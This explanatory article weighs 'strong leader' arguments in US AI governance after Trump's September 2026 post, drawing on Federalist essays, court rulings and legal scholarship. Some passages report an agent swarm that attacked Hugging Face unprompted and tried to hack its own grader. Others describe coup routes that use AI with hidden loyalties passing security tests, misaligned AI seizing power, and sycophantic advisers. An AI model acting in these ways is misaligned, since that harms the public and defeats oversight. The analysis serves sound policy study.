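# "Strong leader" arguments in AI governance and public trust in what political leaders say about AI regulation

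## What did President Trump say about AI guardrails in September 2026, and what was he answering?

On September 14, 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He was replying to the heads of AI companies, who had called over the weekend for slower development, with some wanting the government to enforce it. His post made a strong-leader argument, which claims that a capable person in high office can control AI well enough to make new laws or regulators unnecessary. The rival view favors institutional oversight, meaning control through laws, agencies, courts and audits that bind whoever holds office.

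### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build them. By 2026 these models answered questions and also worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, alone or in large groups. "Guardrails" is the usual word in US politics for limits on how anyone builds or uses AI. It covers both criminal laws and a company's own promises, so a politician can favor guardrails without agreeing to any particular limit.

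The legal form of a limit matters because a statute can put duties directly on companies and stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over his veto. One statute proposed as of September 2026 was a bill by Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of frontier models to protect against catastrophic risks under federal supervision.

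An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to the White House in 2025 and then, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. That order, from June 2026, created a process for the government to review the national security risks of advanced systems before their release, but Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, describes the process as voluntary. The order's firm requirements were for the security agencies, which had to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*.

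On September 29, Trump and six AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. A company that breaks such a pledge usually faces no legal penalty. The Associated Press headline was *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### A resignation and an essay

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel. He said developers were building minds at or above the human level without understanding what those minds want. He and another Anthropic researcher warned that week that AI could lead to human extinction, according to *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

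On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked for the attack, which had nothing to do with the agents' task, and the agents also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions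 of dollars in damage.

The essay is not a call to stop. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of competitors.
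2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how anyone would verify it.

Any company can take the first step by itself, but only a government can require every company to take it. Amodei says that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support, and the third step is diplomacy. So much of what Trump was answering was a request for government action. A president is better placed than a regulator to do some of this work, such as holding talks with Beijing.

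Rivals backed the essay within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

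They agreed that the pace was too fast, but their public statements differ on what the government should do about it. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Altman's post that weekend mentioned government help for international coordination, though OpenAI as a company has called for mandatory national safety requirements. Musk's endorsement was three words long. Amodei had already argued in June that the government should have legal power to block dangerous systems, and that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The call for a slower pace and the support of competitors were new in September.

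Critics saw self-interest in the labs' proposals. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for a concentration of power in Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance called the proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, the process by which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford the lawyers and safety teams that new rules would require, and small ones often can't. It is relevant to who should write the rules and how, but it isn't evidence about whether the July attack was a warning of something worse.

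David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied more sharply that the executives set the pace, so they could slow down by themselves. This is a good argument against any company that claims to be helpless. It is weaker against the second step of Amodei's plan, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and companies that want to slow down together may need the government's help to do it legally.

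### From Ireland to Truth Social

Trump first responded on Sunday, September 13, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, where reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, before blaming unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, took his remarks as an acknowledgment that some regulation was necessary, but noted that he gave no specifics.

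By Monday morning, September 14, Trump had dropped the concession. He posted that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart ("High IQ!") president, and that the country "has that, in spades". In other posts that day he told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose" and called the safety fears a hoax, comparing them to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments. He also asked why industry leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*.

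### The post, claim by claim

**A strong and smart president is the only control needed.** Reporters read this claim in two ways. The Associated Press took Trump to mean that he was a sufficient guardrail, while Kight and colleagues wrote that he was insisting on sole authority to regulate AI. Under the first reading, a new law would be unnecessary but would not intrude on the president's authority, whereas under the second, Congress should stay out. The wording of the post fits the first reading better, since it concerns what AI "needs" and not who may act. The post also claims both that a president with certain qualities is enough and that Trump has those qualities, and a reader could accept the first claim but reject the second.

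Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and promised that it would continue to do so. His example was Amodei, who he said was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". This claim is about past actions, so in principle it can be checked, but reporters could not establish which actions he meant. TechSpot noted in *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* that he did not elaborate. As background, the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

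The administration had been hard on some companies. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in June, AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation program were complaining that his "ad hoc crackdown" was worse than anything Biden had proposed. But being hard on a company doesn't necessarily prevent harm, and the phrase "potentially bad" is loose enough to cover almost any dispute with a supplier. To show that the government had prevented a harm, Trump would have had to say what Anthropic was about to do and how the government's action averted it.

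**Criminal and regulatory power already exists.** The post calls this power "tremendous" but mentions no statute, agency or court case, and reporters could not determine which powers Trump had in mind. A later section covers whether US law contains them. This claim is in tension with the first, because criminal and regulatory powers come from laws that earlier Congresses passed, and prosecutors, agencies and courts have to apply them. If those powers keep AI safe, the president is not the only control, and the argument becomes the milder one that existing laws are adequate when someone is willing to use them. The June order also fits this claim a little awkwardly, since it made the administration's review of new models voluntary. The administration may have had the power to require review and chosen not to use it, but the order is not evidence of that power.

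Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers", and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". This treats two groups with different complaints as one. Some people worry about what frontier models might do, while others don't want a large building that uses a lot of power nearby. The second group is large. Roytburg cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. Two of Trump's allies, Vivek Ramaswamy, running for governor of Ohio, and Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, supported efforts to halt data center construction in their states. "Conspiracy" is also an odd word for executives who signed public statements, since a conspiracy is secret.

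The claim about China has more substance. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink. Amodei takes that risk seriously. His essay presents coordinated pacing as a way to buy time without giving up the lead, and Heck's list of requests included blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. The two sides disagree about whether a slowdown can avoid helping China, and nobody in this exchange settled the question. As for China being happy, its Foreign Ministry had also publicly dismissed the existential fears as "fear-mongering".

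### Where the argument came from, and what it asks people to trust

The Associated Press traced the spirit of Trump's September 14 post to his 2016 line, "I alone can fix it". In December 2025, arguing in the Oval Office for a unified approach to AI, he said that China is unified because it has "one vote", President Xi Jinping's. He added that the American system is different but good, Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported. Yet in November 2025 he had demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI to replace a patchwork of state rules, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump melts down over 'Black George Washington'*. He was objecting to regulation by the states, so that demand doesn't flatly contradict his September 2026 post, but it did call for a rule, whereas the later post said a person would be enough.

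Relying on a person in this way requires trusting them, which can mean at least three things. People can trust a leader's honesty, believing that what the leader reports is true or at least sincere. They can trust the leader's competence, which for AI includes judging technical warnings and choosing a response that works. Or they can trust the leader's promise to act when needed, even if acting requires sacrifice. In his post, Trump asks readers for all three. "Has stopped" is a report that readers must take on his word, "High IQ" is a claim to competence, and the line about continuing to stop companies is a promise.

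Voters' trust in Trump can differ from their expectations of how he would treat AI companies. A voter might think him sincere and shrewd but doubt that he would hold back a powerful model if doing so hurt the stock market, since he called the industry a golden goose on the same day. Another might discount half of what he says but feel sure that he would punish a company he dislikes, citing Anthropic as proof. A pollster who asks both whether they approve of the president's handling of AI could get the same answer for different reasons.

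## What is the best case for relying on a strong leader, and what are the objections?

Trump's post of September 14 stated a conclusion and gave little argument for it. Better arguments exist, and most of them are more than two centuries old, because people were defending strong executives long before anyone worried about AI. Put in order, the strongest version runs like this:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures act.
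2. Some threats from AI call for immediate and secret decisions.
3. Voters can blame one visible person for a failure, while the members of a committee can blame one another.
4. Industries can capture the agencies that regulate them.
5. Rules may slow a country down while its rivals press ahead.
6. Therefore a country should rely on a strong and capable leader to control AI, and it needs no new laws or regulators.

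All five premises are at least partly true. According to each, a leader would do some job better than a legislature or an agency. The conclusion goes further by dispensing with new laws and regulators altogether.

### Hamilton on energy in the executive

Alexander Hamilton wrote the classic defense of a strong executive in March 1788, when New York had yet to ratify the US Constitution. Some of his opponents thought that a vigorous executive had no place in a republic. Hamilton (1788) answered in *The Federalist 70* that a feeble executive means a badly run government, whatever the theory behind it. He thought an executive's "energy", or capacity to act, depended on unity, a long enough term, adequate support and sufficient powers. Most of the essay is about unity. He wrote that one man will generally show more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group, and that these qualities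 diminish as the group grows.

Hamilton's explanation is mostly about vanity. He argued that people of equal rank quarrel, and that they oppose a plan because they didn't help make it or because they dislike the person who did. If they were consulted and objected, they feel bound in honor to make the plan fail. He thought a legislature has to put up with this, but that it could be disastrous in an executive fighting a war.

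He also argued that a plural executive hides mistakes. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and some of the appointments were scandalous. The governor blamed the council, which blamed his nominations, and the public never found out who was responsible. A single executive has no one else to blame, so the people can watch him more closely.

Hamilton even thought a small group was more dangerous than one person, because a few people can easily combine their influence. He argued that Rome's ten Decemvirs were more to be dreaded together than any one of them would have been alone. A defender of the strong-leader argument could say the same of AI executives who agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI.

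But Hamilton wanted a strong executive alongside a legislature, not in place of one. In the same essay, he wrote that a numerous legislature is best suited to "deliberation and wisdom", and that quick decisions in a legislature are more often an evil than a benefit. He also required the executive to depend on the people and answer for his actions. Even the Roman dictator, Hamilton's example of a leader who took absolute power in a crisis, held an office that normally expired after six months.

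The essay still carries legal weight. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the 6–3 decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts borrowed Hamilton's complaint about concealed faults and destroyed responsibility. The official summary of *Trump v. Slaughter* describes a "Chief Magistrate" with whom "the buck stops". Critics dispute the history, and The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of cherry-picking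 his evidence.

The ruling gives the strong-leader argument only limited support. It settles who commands the officials who carry out a statute, and it rests partly on the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The president can fulfill that duty only if there are laws to execute. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried in a separate opinion about how much legislative and judicial power Congress had given to agencies that the president now controls. He wanted those powers returned to Congress and the courts.

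### How well the premises hold up

Supporters of a strong leader are right that AI advances faster than Congress legislates. In October 2025, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein predicted in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI should be producing advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest. It was doing so by the autumn of 2026, within a single two-year Congress. But a statute can set a goal, such as protection against catastrophic risks, and leave the technical details to officials who can revise them. The Thune–Klobuchar bill took roughly that approach.

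Such a law adds a power to compel a company that refuses, and a duty on officials to use that power. A defender of strong leaders overlooks both in replying that the law hands the judgment back to the executive, so Congress might as well have left the matter alone. A better reply is that bad statutes are hard to repeal. Congress can limit that problem by giving a law an expiry date, though it then has to agree again to renew it.

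Some decisions need to be secret. Congress shouldn't vote on how to answer a cyberattack while it is happening, or publish the details of an unpatched weakness. But secrecy undermines Hamilton's argument that a single executive lets the public see who is at fault, because the public can't blame anyone for a decision it never hears about. Trump's unexplained claim to have stopped AI "people" is an example. Presidents could brief selected members of Congress in secret, or ask a judge to approve some actions behind closed doors. Both arrangements work only if those members or the judge have the authority to object, which means the president is no longer the only control.

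Elections are the main way voters punish a president, and they come late. Amodei put the danger from a more capable swarm of agents at 6 to 12 months away, but the next presidential election was more than two years after his essay. Voters also have to judge a whole presidency at once. *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, by Brownstein and a fellow law professor at the University of California, Davis, makes this point and adds that a second-term president faces no further election, which is Trump's situation. And if a president's mistake let an AI system do irreversible damage, voting against the president would not undo it.

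The defender can reasonably answer that regulators never face elections. Brownstein's article concedes that presidential control over agencies brings more political accountability than the independent agencies had, but objects to the concentration of unchecked power that comes with it. In *Slaughter*, Roberts described a chain in which officials stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). A president also has reasons to care before election day, including midterms, impeachment and reputation.

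Lawsuits, like elections, can come late, but a requirement to test a model before its release applies before any harm occurs. A president with the legal power could impose such tests case by case, but companies would know in advance to expect one only if there were a rule.

The economist George Stigler held that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, an idea known as regulatory capture. Jones and McLaughlin (2025), in *The AI bull case for the republic*, quote him and cite compliance costs of $50,100 per employee for small manufacturers and $24,800 for large corporations. The figures are about manufacturing, but they give some support to Vance's "Trojan horse" remark. Jones and McLaughlin want AI to be used to cut regulations so that power returns from the bureaucracy to elected officials. Jones has a stake in this as chief executive of the company that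 ran Virginia's pilot program for cutting regulations with AI.

Replacing an agency with a president doesn't remove an industry's incentive to capture its regulator, though. An industry that would have lobbied a commission will lobby the White House, where it has fewer people to win over. Defenders of a strong leader can correctly reply that the press watches a president far more closely than it watches a commissioner, which makes capture riskier for the president. But companies can still offer a president things that a commissioner has less use for, such as campaign money and good economic news.

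Jones and McLaughlin also quote James Madison's warning that every new regulation brings "a new harvest to those who watch the change". Madison wrote this in *Federalist* No. 62, where he criticized laws that change too often and defended a Senate that would make them more stable. His worry applies at least as well to a policy that one person can reverse overnight. Trump, for example, made a concession about guardrails in Doonbeg on a Sunday and had dropped it by the next morning.

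The rivalry argument starts from the claim that whoever wins AI wins, which Trump repeated in the post, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Even if this is right and delay is harmful, it doesn't follow that a leader should take the place of rules, because a leader who really restrains AI companies also slows them down. If he never slows them down, he provides little protection. The argument therefore supports having few limits, whoever sets them.

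A defender could answer that a leader can limit intervention to the cases that matter, while a rule burdens everyone it covers. This is an advantage when the leader chooses well, but it also makes policy less predictable, which is presumably why the executives who complained to Politico in June disliked Trump's "ad hoc crackdown".

### What one person can know, and who comes next

None of the premises is about whether the leader understands AI. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires judging evaluations that specialists disagree about, and a president also has to deal with wars and budgets. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most policy-minded presidents could personally follow only 20 or perhaps 30 major issues and had to delegate the rest.

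Defenders reply that a president doesn't need to know how a model works, any more than he needs to know how to fly a bomber, provided that he picks good advisers and asks good questions. They also argue that the supposed alternative, a neutral agency of experts, may be a myth. Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that faith in such agencies soon came to look "quaint". These replies are reasonable, but the first one changes the claim. If the president's judgment is good because his advisers are good, the country is relying on the advisers too, and it matters whether they can tell him he is wrong without losing their jobs.

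AI itself might supply the missing knowledge. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects presidents to acquire a private AI adviser. The president would consult a central system connected to specialist agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. One agent might brief the president on an adversary, another might analyze the law, and a third might test the president's plans for flaws. DiNapoli gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. Better analysis might have corrected the estimate.

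Such an adviser would help with the problem of knowledge, but DiNapoli himself warns of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In a president's office, it could create "a dangerous echo chamber". He also cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned based on AI insights, and 38% would trust AI to decide for them. He asks whether the Constitution would let a president do the same. The question is awkward for the strong-leader argument, because a president who defers to a machine no longer supplies the judgment that was supposed to make AI safe. And if a frontier company built the underlying model, the president would be using that company's product to help decide whether its products were dangerous.

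Any protection that comes from a president's personal qualities ends when he leaves office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith asked why more presidential control had to be a bad thing. Rozenshtein replied that there are sometimes good dictators, "but the problem is: what about the next guy?" Goldsmith objected to the word "dictatorship" because voters elect the president, and asked Rozenshtein to assume an AI system constrained by law.

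Goldsmith's objection is fair, but it brings the law back into the argument. A defender who wants to leave the law out can say that voters will choose another strong and smart president, and that a bad president could fail to enforce a statute anyway. A statute can go unenforced, but it gives courts, Congress and the public a standard to hold that president to, and it remains in place for the next one. Without a statute, voters would have to choose well repeatedly. If they chose someone both able and willing to control AI four times out of five, which is a generous assumption, and each choice were independent, the chance of four such presidents in a row would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

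### Emergencies and standing law

The best reason for having a strong executive is speed, and a country can act quickly without giving up on law. Congress can decide in advance what a president may do in an emergency. When Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March 1933, he relied on a statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. A law on AI could similarly let the president suspend the release of a model at once, for example, and require him to explain the decision to a court within a month.

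*The Federalist 51*, probably by Madison (1788), gives the reasoning behind such an arrangement. Madison wrote that no government would be necessary "if men were angels". Since humans govern other humans, he argued, the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". He thought elections were the primary control, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted to give each branch the means and the motive to resist the others.

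Madison would have agreed with Trump that Amodei is no angel, and he would have said the same of presidents.

Madison thought legislatures naturally dominate republics, so the executive might need strengthening. But he doubted that an absolute veto over legislation was the right tool, because a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Both worries apply to a president who alone decides when to restrain AI. He may do nothing about risks that build slowly and then do too much in a crisis, or he may abuse the power to harm a company he dislikes.

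The best reply from defenders of strong leaders is that nobody can foresee every emergency. At the start of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money without authorization. Had he waited for permission, he might have lost the country. The point is serious, since no AI statute will cover everything. Lincoln went to Congress afterward, and it approved much of what he had done. His case therefore supports acting first and answering for it later, but it doesn't show that a country is better off without the laws it could have written beforehand.

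### What it would take to reach "only"

The five premises, taken together, support a strong executive who acts under law. They are good reasons to give a president the power to act quickly, a single line of command and some freedom from detailed rules. Getting from there to a president as the only control requires further premises, which are much harder to defend:

- Every president, or nearly every one, will be able to judge AI risks and willing to act on them.
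- Someone will notice and correct a president's mistakes before they do irreversible harm, even when the decisions are secret.
- A new law would do more harm than good, even if it only gave the president more power over AI companies.

The last of these matters most for policy. The national law that Anthropic's Sarah Heck asked for would let the government block unsafe models, so a president who meant to restrain the companies should find it useful. A defender of relying on a strong leader could object that new powers bring new duties, lawsuits and a permanent agency. The defender could also say, as Trump did, that the president already has all the power he needs, but that returns to the milder argument about existing law.

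### AI in the hands of the overseer

AI may increase the leader's power, which we have so far treated as fixed. In his lecture, Rozenshtein describes five ways this could happen in the United States. He argues that none of them requires superintelligence and that all fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. He still thinks government should use AI. He used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, where he learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern.

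**Emergency powers.** Presidents gain power in emergencies, and courts usually defer to them. The main limit has been that emergencies end. AI could remove that limit by letting adversaries attack cheaply and constantly. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign attack on banks, water plants or the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes emergency laws, and AI systems start to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the surveillance stays on for the next one. He also suggests that politicians could use the race with China to justify a permanent emergency, which would make the rivalry premise a source of presidential power.

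Rozenshtein may overstate how far courts defer. He cites Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power in use, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind them doesn't authorize tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Still, the ruling came about a year after Trump imposed the first of them, and judges may be less willing to overrule a president on his response to an attack on the power grid than on import taxes.

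The US has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and the government has never had the staff to enforce them all, so prosecutors choose their cases and most minor violations go unpunished. An AI system could find every violation, such as every overstayed visa, and automatically start a case against each person. A president could call this a duty, since the Constitution tells him to execute the laws faithfully. But punishment would be far harsher than Congress intended, because Congress set the penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore small offenses. A president could also use complete detection to pick targets, since almost any large company has broken some rule.

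**Information.** US courts place few limits on what the government itself may say. In practice, the government was limited by the number of people it needed to spread its messages, and AI removes most of that limit. In Rozenshtein's scenario, set in 2027, a president under investigation sends tailored messages to millions of people. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime reads, alongside fake local statistics, that the inquiry threatens police funding. A law student next door reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. Platforms, under pressure from the White House, bury news of the hearings. If this worked even moderately well, it would weaken the premise about blame, because voters can punish a leader only for what they find out.

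**National security.** Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI systems that nobody can fully explain, used in programs that few people are allowed to see. In his example, a foreign AI system probes the US power grid at 3:47 a.m. The American military's AI detects it in 30 milliseconds and picks a counterattack in under a second. Within three minutes it has disrupted the attacker's air defenses, communications and power supply. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, and the president is told at breakfast.

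The example is hypothetical, but it exposes a weakness in the speed premise, one that Rozenshtein says little about. A threat that moves too fast for Congress may also move too fast for a president. In this case, the people who wrote the system's instructions beforehand made the real decision, and a legislature can supervise that work at a normal pace.

**Control of the bureaucracy.** According to the unitary executive theory, the president must control everything the executive branch does, but in practice no president could. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would say "Do this! Do that!" as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change that. Developers would train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on a president's speeches, orders and posts, and officials would have to check their decisions against it. Staff would periodically show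 the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct any drift. Officials could then apply the president's likely views even to matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labels.

The legal obstacles to this have shrunk since the lecture. As Rozenshtein expected, *Slaughter* gave the president the power to dismiss agency heads, though on the same day the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her case continues. The executive branch also uses a great deal of AI already. Its April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Most of these uses presumably have nothing to do with presidential control.

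### Replies to Rozenshtein, and his remedies

Goldsmith doubted that the plan would work. He asked how a commander could have learned from a model whether Trump wanted a second strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, when Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted it. Rozenshtein admitted that Trump's preferences are "unstable" and that AI would help least in such prominent cases. But he argued that the model only has to follow the president's wishes better than distant officials do, across thousands of decisions that no political appointee looks at.

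Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn things from one another that the president doesn't know. He was "very skeptical" that the government had the competence to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it wouldn't happen everywhere at once, but thought that a model to score asylum applications, for example, would be easy to build. He added that even a 10% increase in executive power would matter a great deal.

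DiNapoli replied that the larger change is in the information flowing up to the president's own AI adviser. He sees some legal limits on this. The Fourth Amendment would restrict what the government could collect about Americans, and the Presidential Records Act may require the White House to keep the prompts and answers. Congress could attach conditions to the funding. But most current restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says a president does not have to obey.

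Rozenshtein says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies, and he lists the weaknesses of most of them himself.

| Remedy | Weakness Rozenshtein sees |
|---|---|
| Congress must approve powerful AI systems before agencies deploy them, and emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days without renewal | The president can veto the law, read it narrowly or ignore it |
| A human makes the critical decisions | The human may simply approve whatever the system proposes |
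| An independent inspector general for AI, with access to classified systems | The agencies may capture the inspector |
| Technical experts for Congress and the courts | Both may understand AI and still defer to the president |
| Audits of companies that sell AI to the government | National security secrecy could exempt the systems that matter most |
| "Law-following AI", which refuses unlawful orders | Nobody has worked out how to train a model to follow the law |

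He also hopes that courts will reconsider the unitary executive theory, because the bureaucracy's slowness and dissent may be what protects the country from tyranny. In *Slaughter*, the Court instead supported the theory.

The veto is the most telling weakness in the strong-leader argument. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a president would usually have to agree to limits on his own use of AI. A defender can reply that a good president would agree. He might, but he would then be accepting that his own strength and intelligence are not enough.

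### Coups that need few people

The president Rozenshtein describes mostly stays within the law. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask what more advanced AI would do for someone who breaks the law. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview about the report, Filan (2025) introduces Davidson as a research fellow at Forethought who works on how quickly AI might advance.

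The report starts from the fact that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so they can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. AI systems that do the same jobs would remove this check unless their designers put it back. The report describes three ways a small group, or one person, could take advantage of its absence.

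In one scenario, a head of state or military commander openly replaces people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The leader could defend each replacement as a way to improve efficiency or compete with a rival, so the change might look like ordinary modernization until few people remained who could refuse an order.

Another possibility is that the head of an AI project secretly builds loyalty to themselves into its systems. The systems pass their security tests, the armed forces deploy them, and they later act on that person's behalf. If the systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

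The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government get sole use of AI systems that are better than any human at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They use that advantage to gain power until no one can stop them.

This gives some support to the strong-leader argument. The head of an AI company might plant a secret loyalty or keep the best system for private use, and a forceful president may be best placed to stop it. But the president is also the most obvious person to take the open route. Early access to a company's systems and command over the people who inspect them would help him do that as well as stop the company. A country that relied on him alone for protection from the companies would have no protection from him.

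The report therefore recommends safeguards that divide control among several parties. AI developers would write rules against helping with a coup and apply them to their own leaders, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups so that no one has a monopoly. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, strengthen their oversight of frontier projects, and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier can't control them all.

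These proposals have drawbacks. Wider access to a dangerous system gives more people the chance to misuse it, and a well-hidden loyalty may be very hard for an auditor to find. Rules on the government's own use of AI also face the obstacle Rozenshtein describes, because the leaders they would restrain have to adopt or at least obey them.

Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong considered how a human coup relates to the older fear that AI systems might seize power for themselves. One commenter granted that a successful AI-enabled coup would be a sort of good news about alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, since the systems would have handed power to the person who asked for it. But the commenter thought that an attempted coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry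 out the seizure and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time.

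## Have other political leaders described AI oversight as a matter of leadership?

Many political leaders have connected AI with leadership, but few of them were making the strong-leader argument. Their statements make three different claims:

- The country must lead, meaning that it should stay ahead of its rivals in AI.
- The leader should convene others, bringing governments and companies together to agree on rules.
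- The leader's own judgment is the safeguard, so new rules are unnecessary.

Only the claim about judgment is a strong-leader argument, because a safeguard that consists of one person's judgment is lost when that person resigns. The country can still stay ahead under a new leader, and rules that a summit produced can stay in force.

The claims are easy to confuse because "leader" can mean whoever is ahead or whoever is in charge. They also tend to appear together, as they did in Trump's remarks of September 2026. Agreeing with him about beating China doesn't commit a listener to the rest, though it might feel that way. Amodei, for example, shares the goal of staying ahead and still wants compulsory testing.

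### Leading as being ahead

On September 1, 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students in a televised lesson that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes this translation from the Russian state outlet RT. The "leader" here is whoever gets ahead in the technology, though people usually repeat the line alone, and it can sound like a claim to personal control from a man who has held power for so long. According to GantNews, Putin then said that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" had a monopoly, and that Russia would share its AI as it shares its nuclear technology. Russia had little to give up by offering this, since it was not ahead. Still, a worry about monopoly is closer to an objection to the strong-leader argument than to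 a version of it.

JD Vance also spoke about national leadership at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He promised to keep the United States in the lead and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He repeated that suspicion 19 months later with his "Trojan horse" remark. Vance did say he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he did not propose anyone to deal with them.

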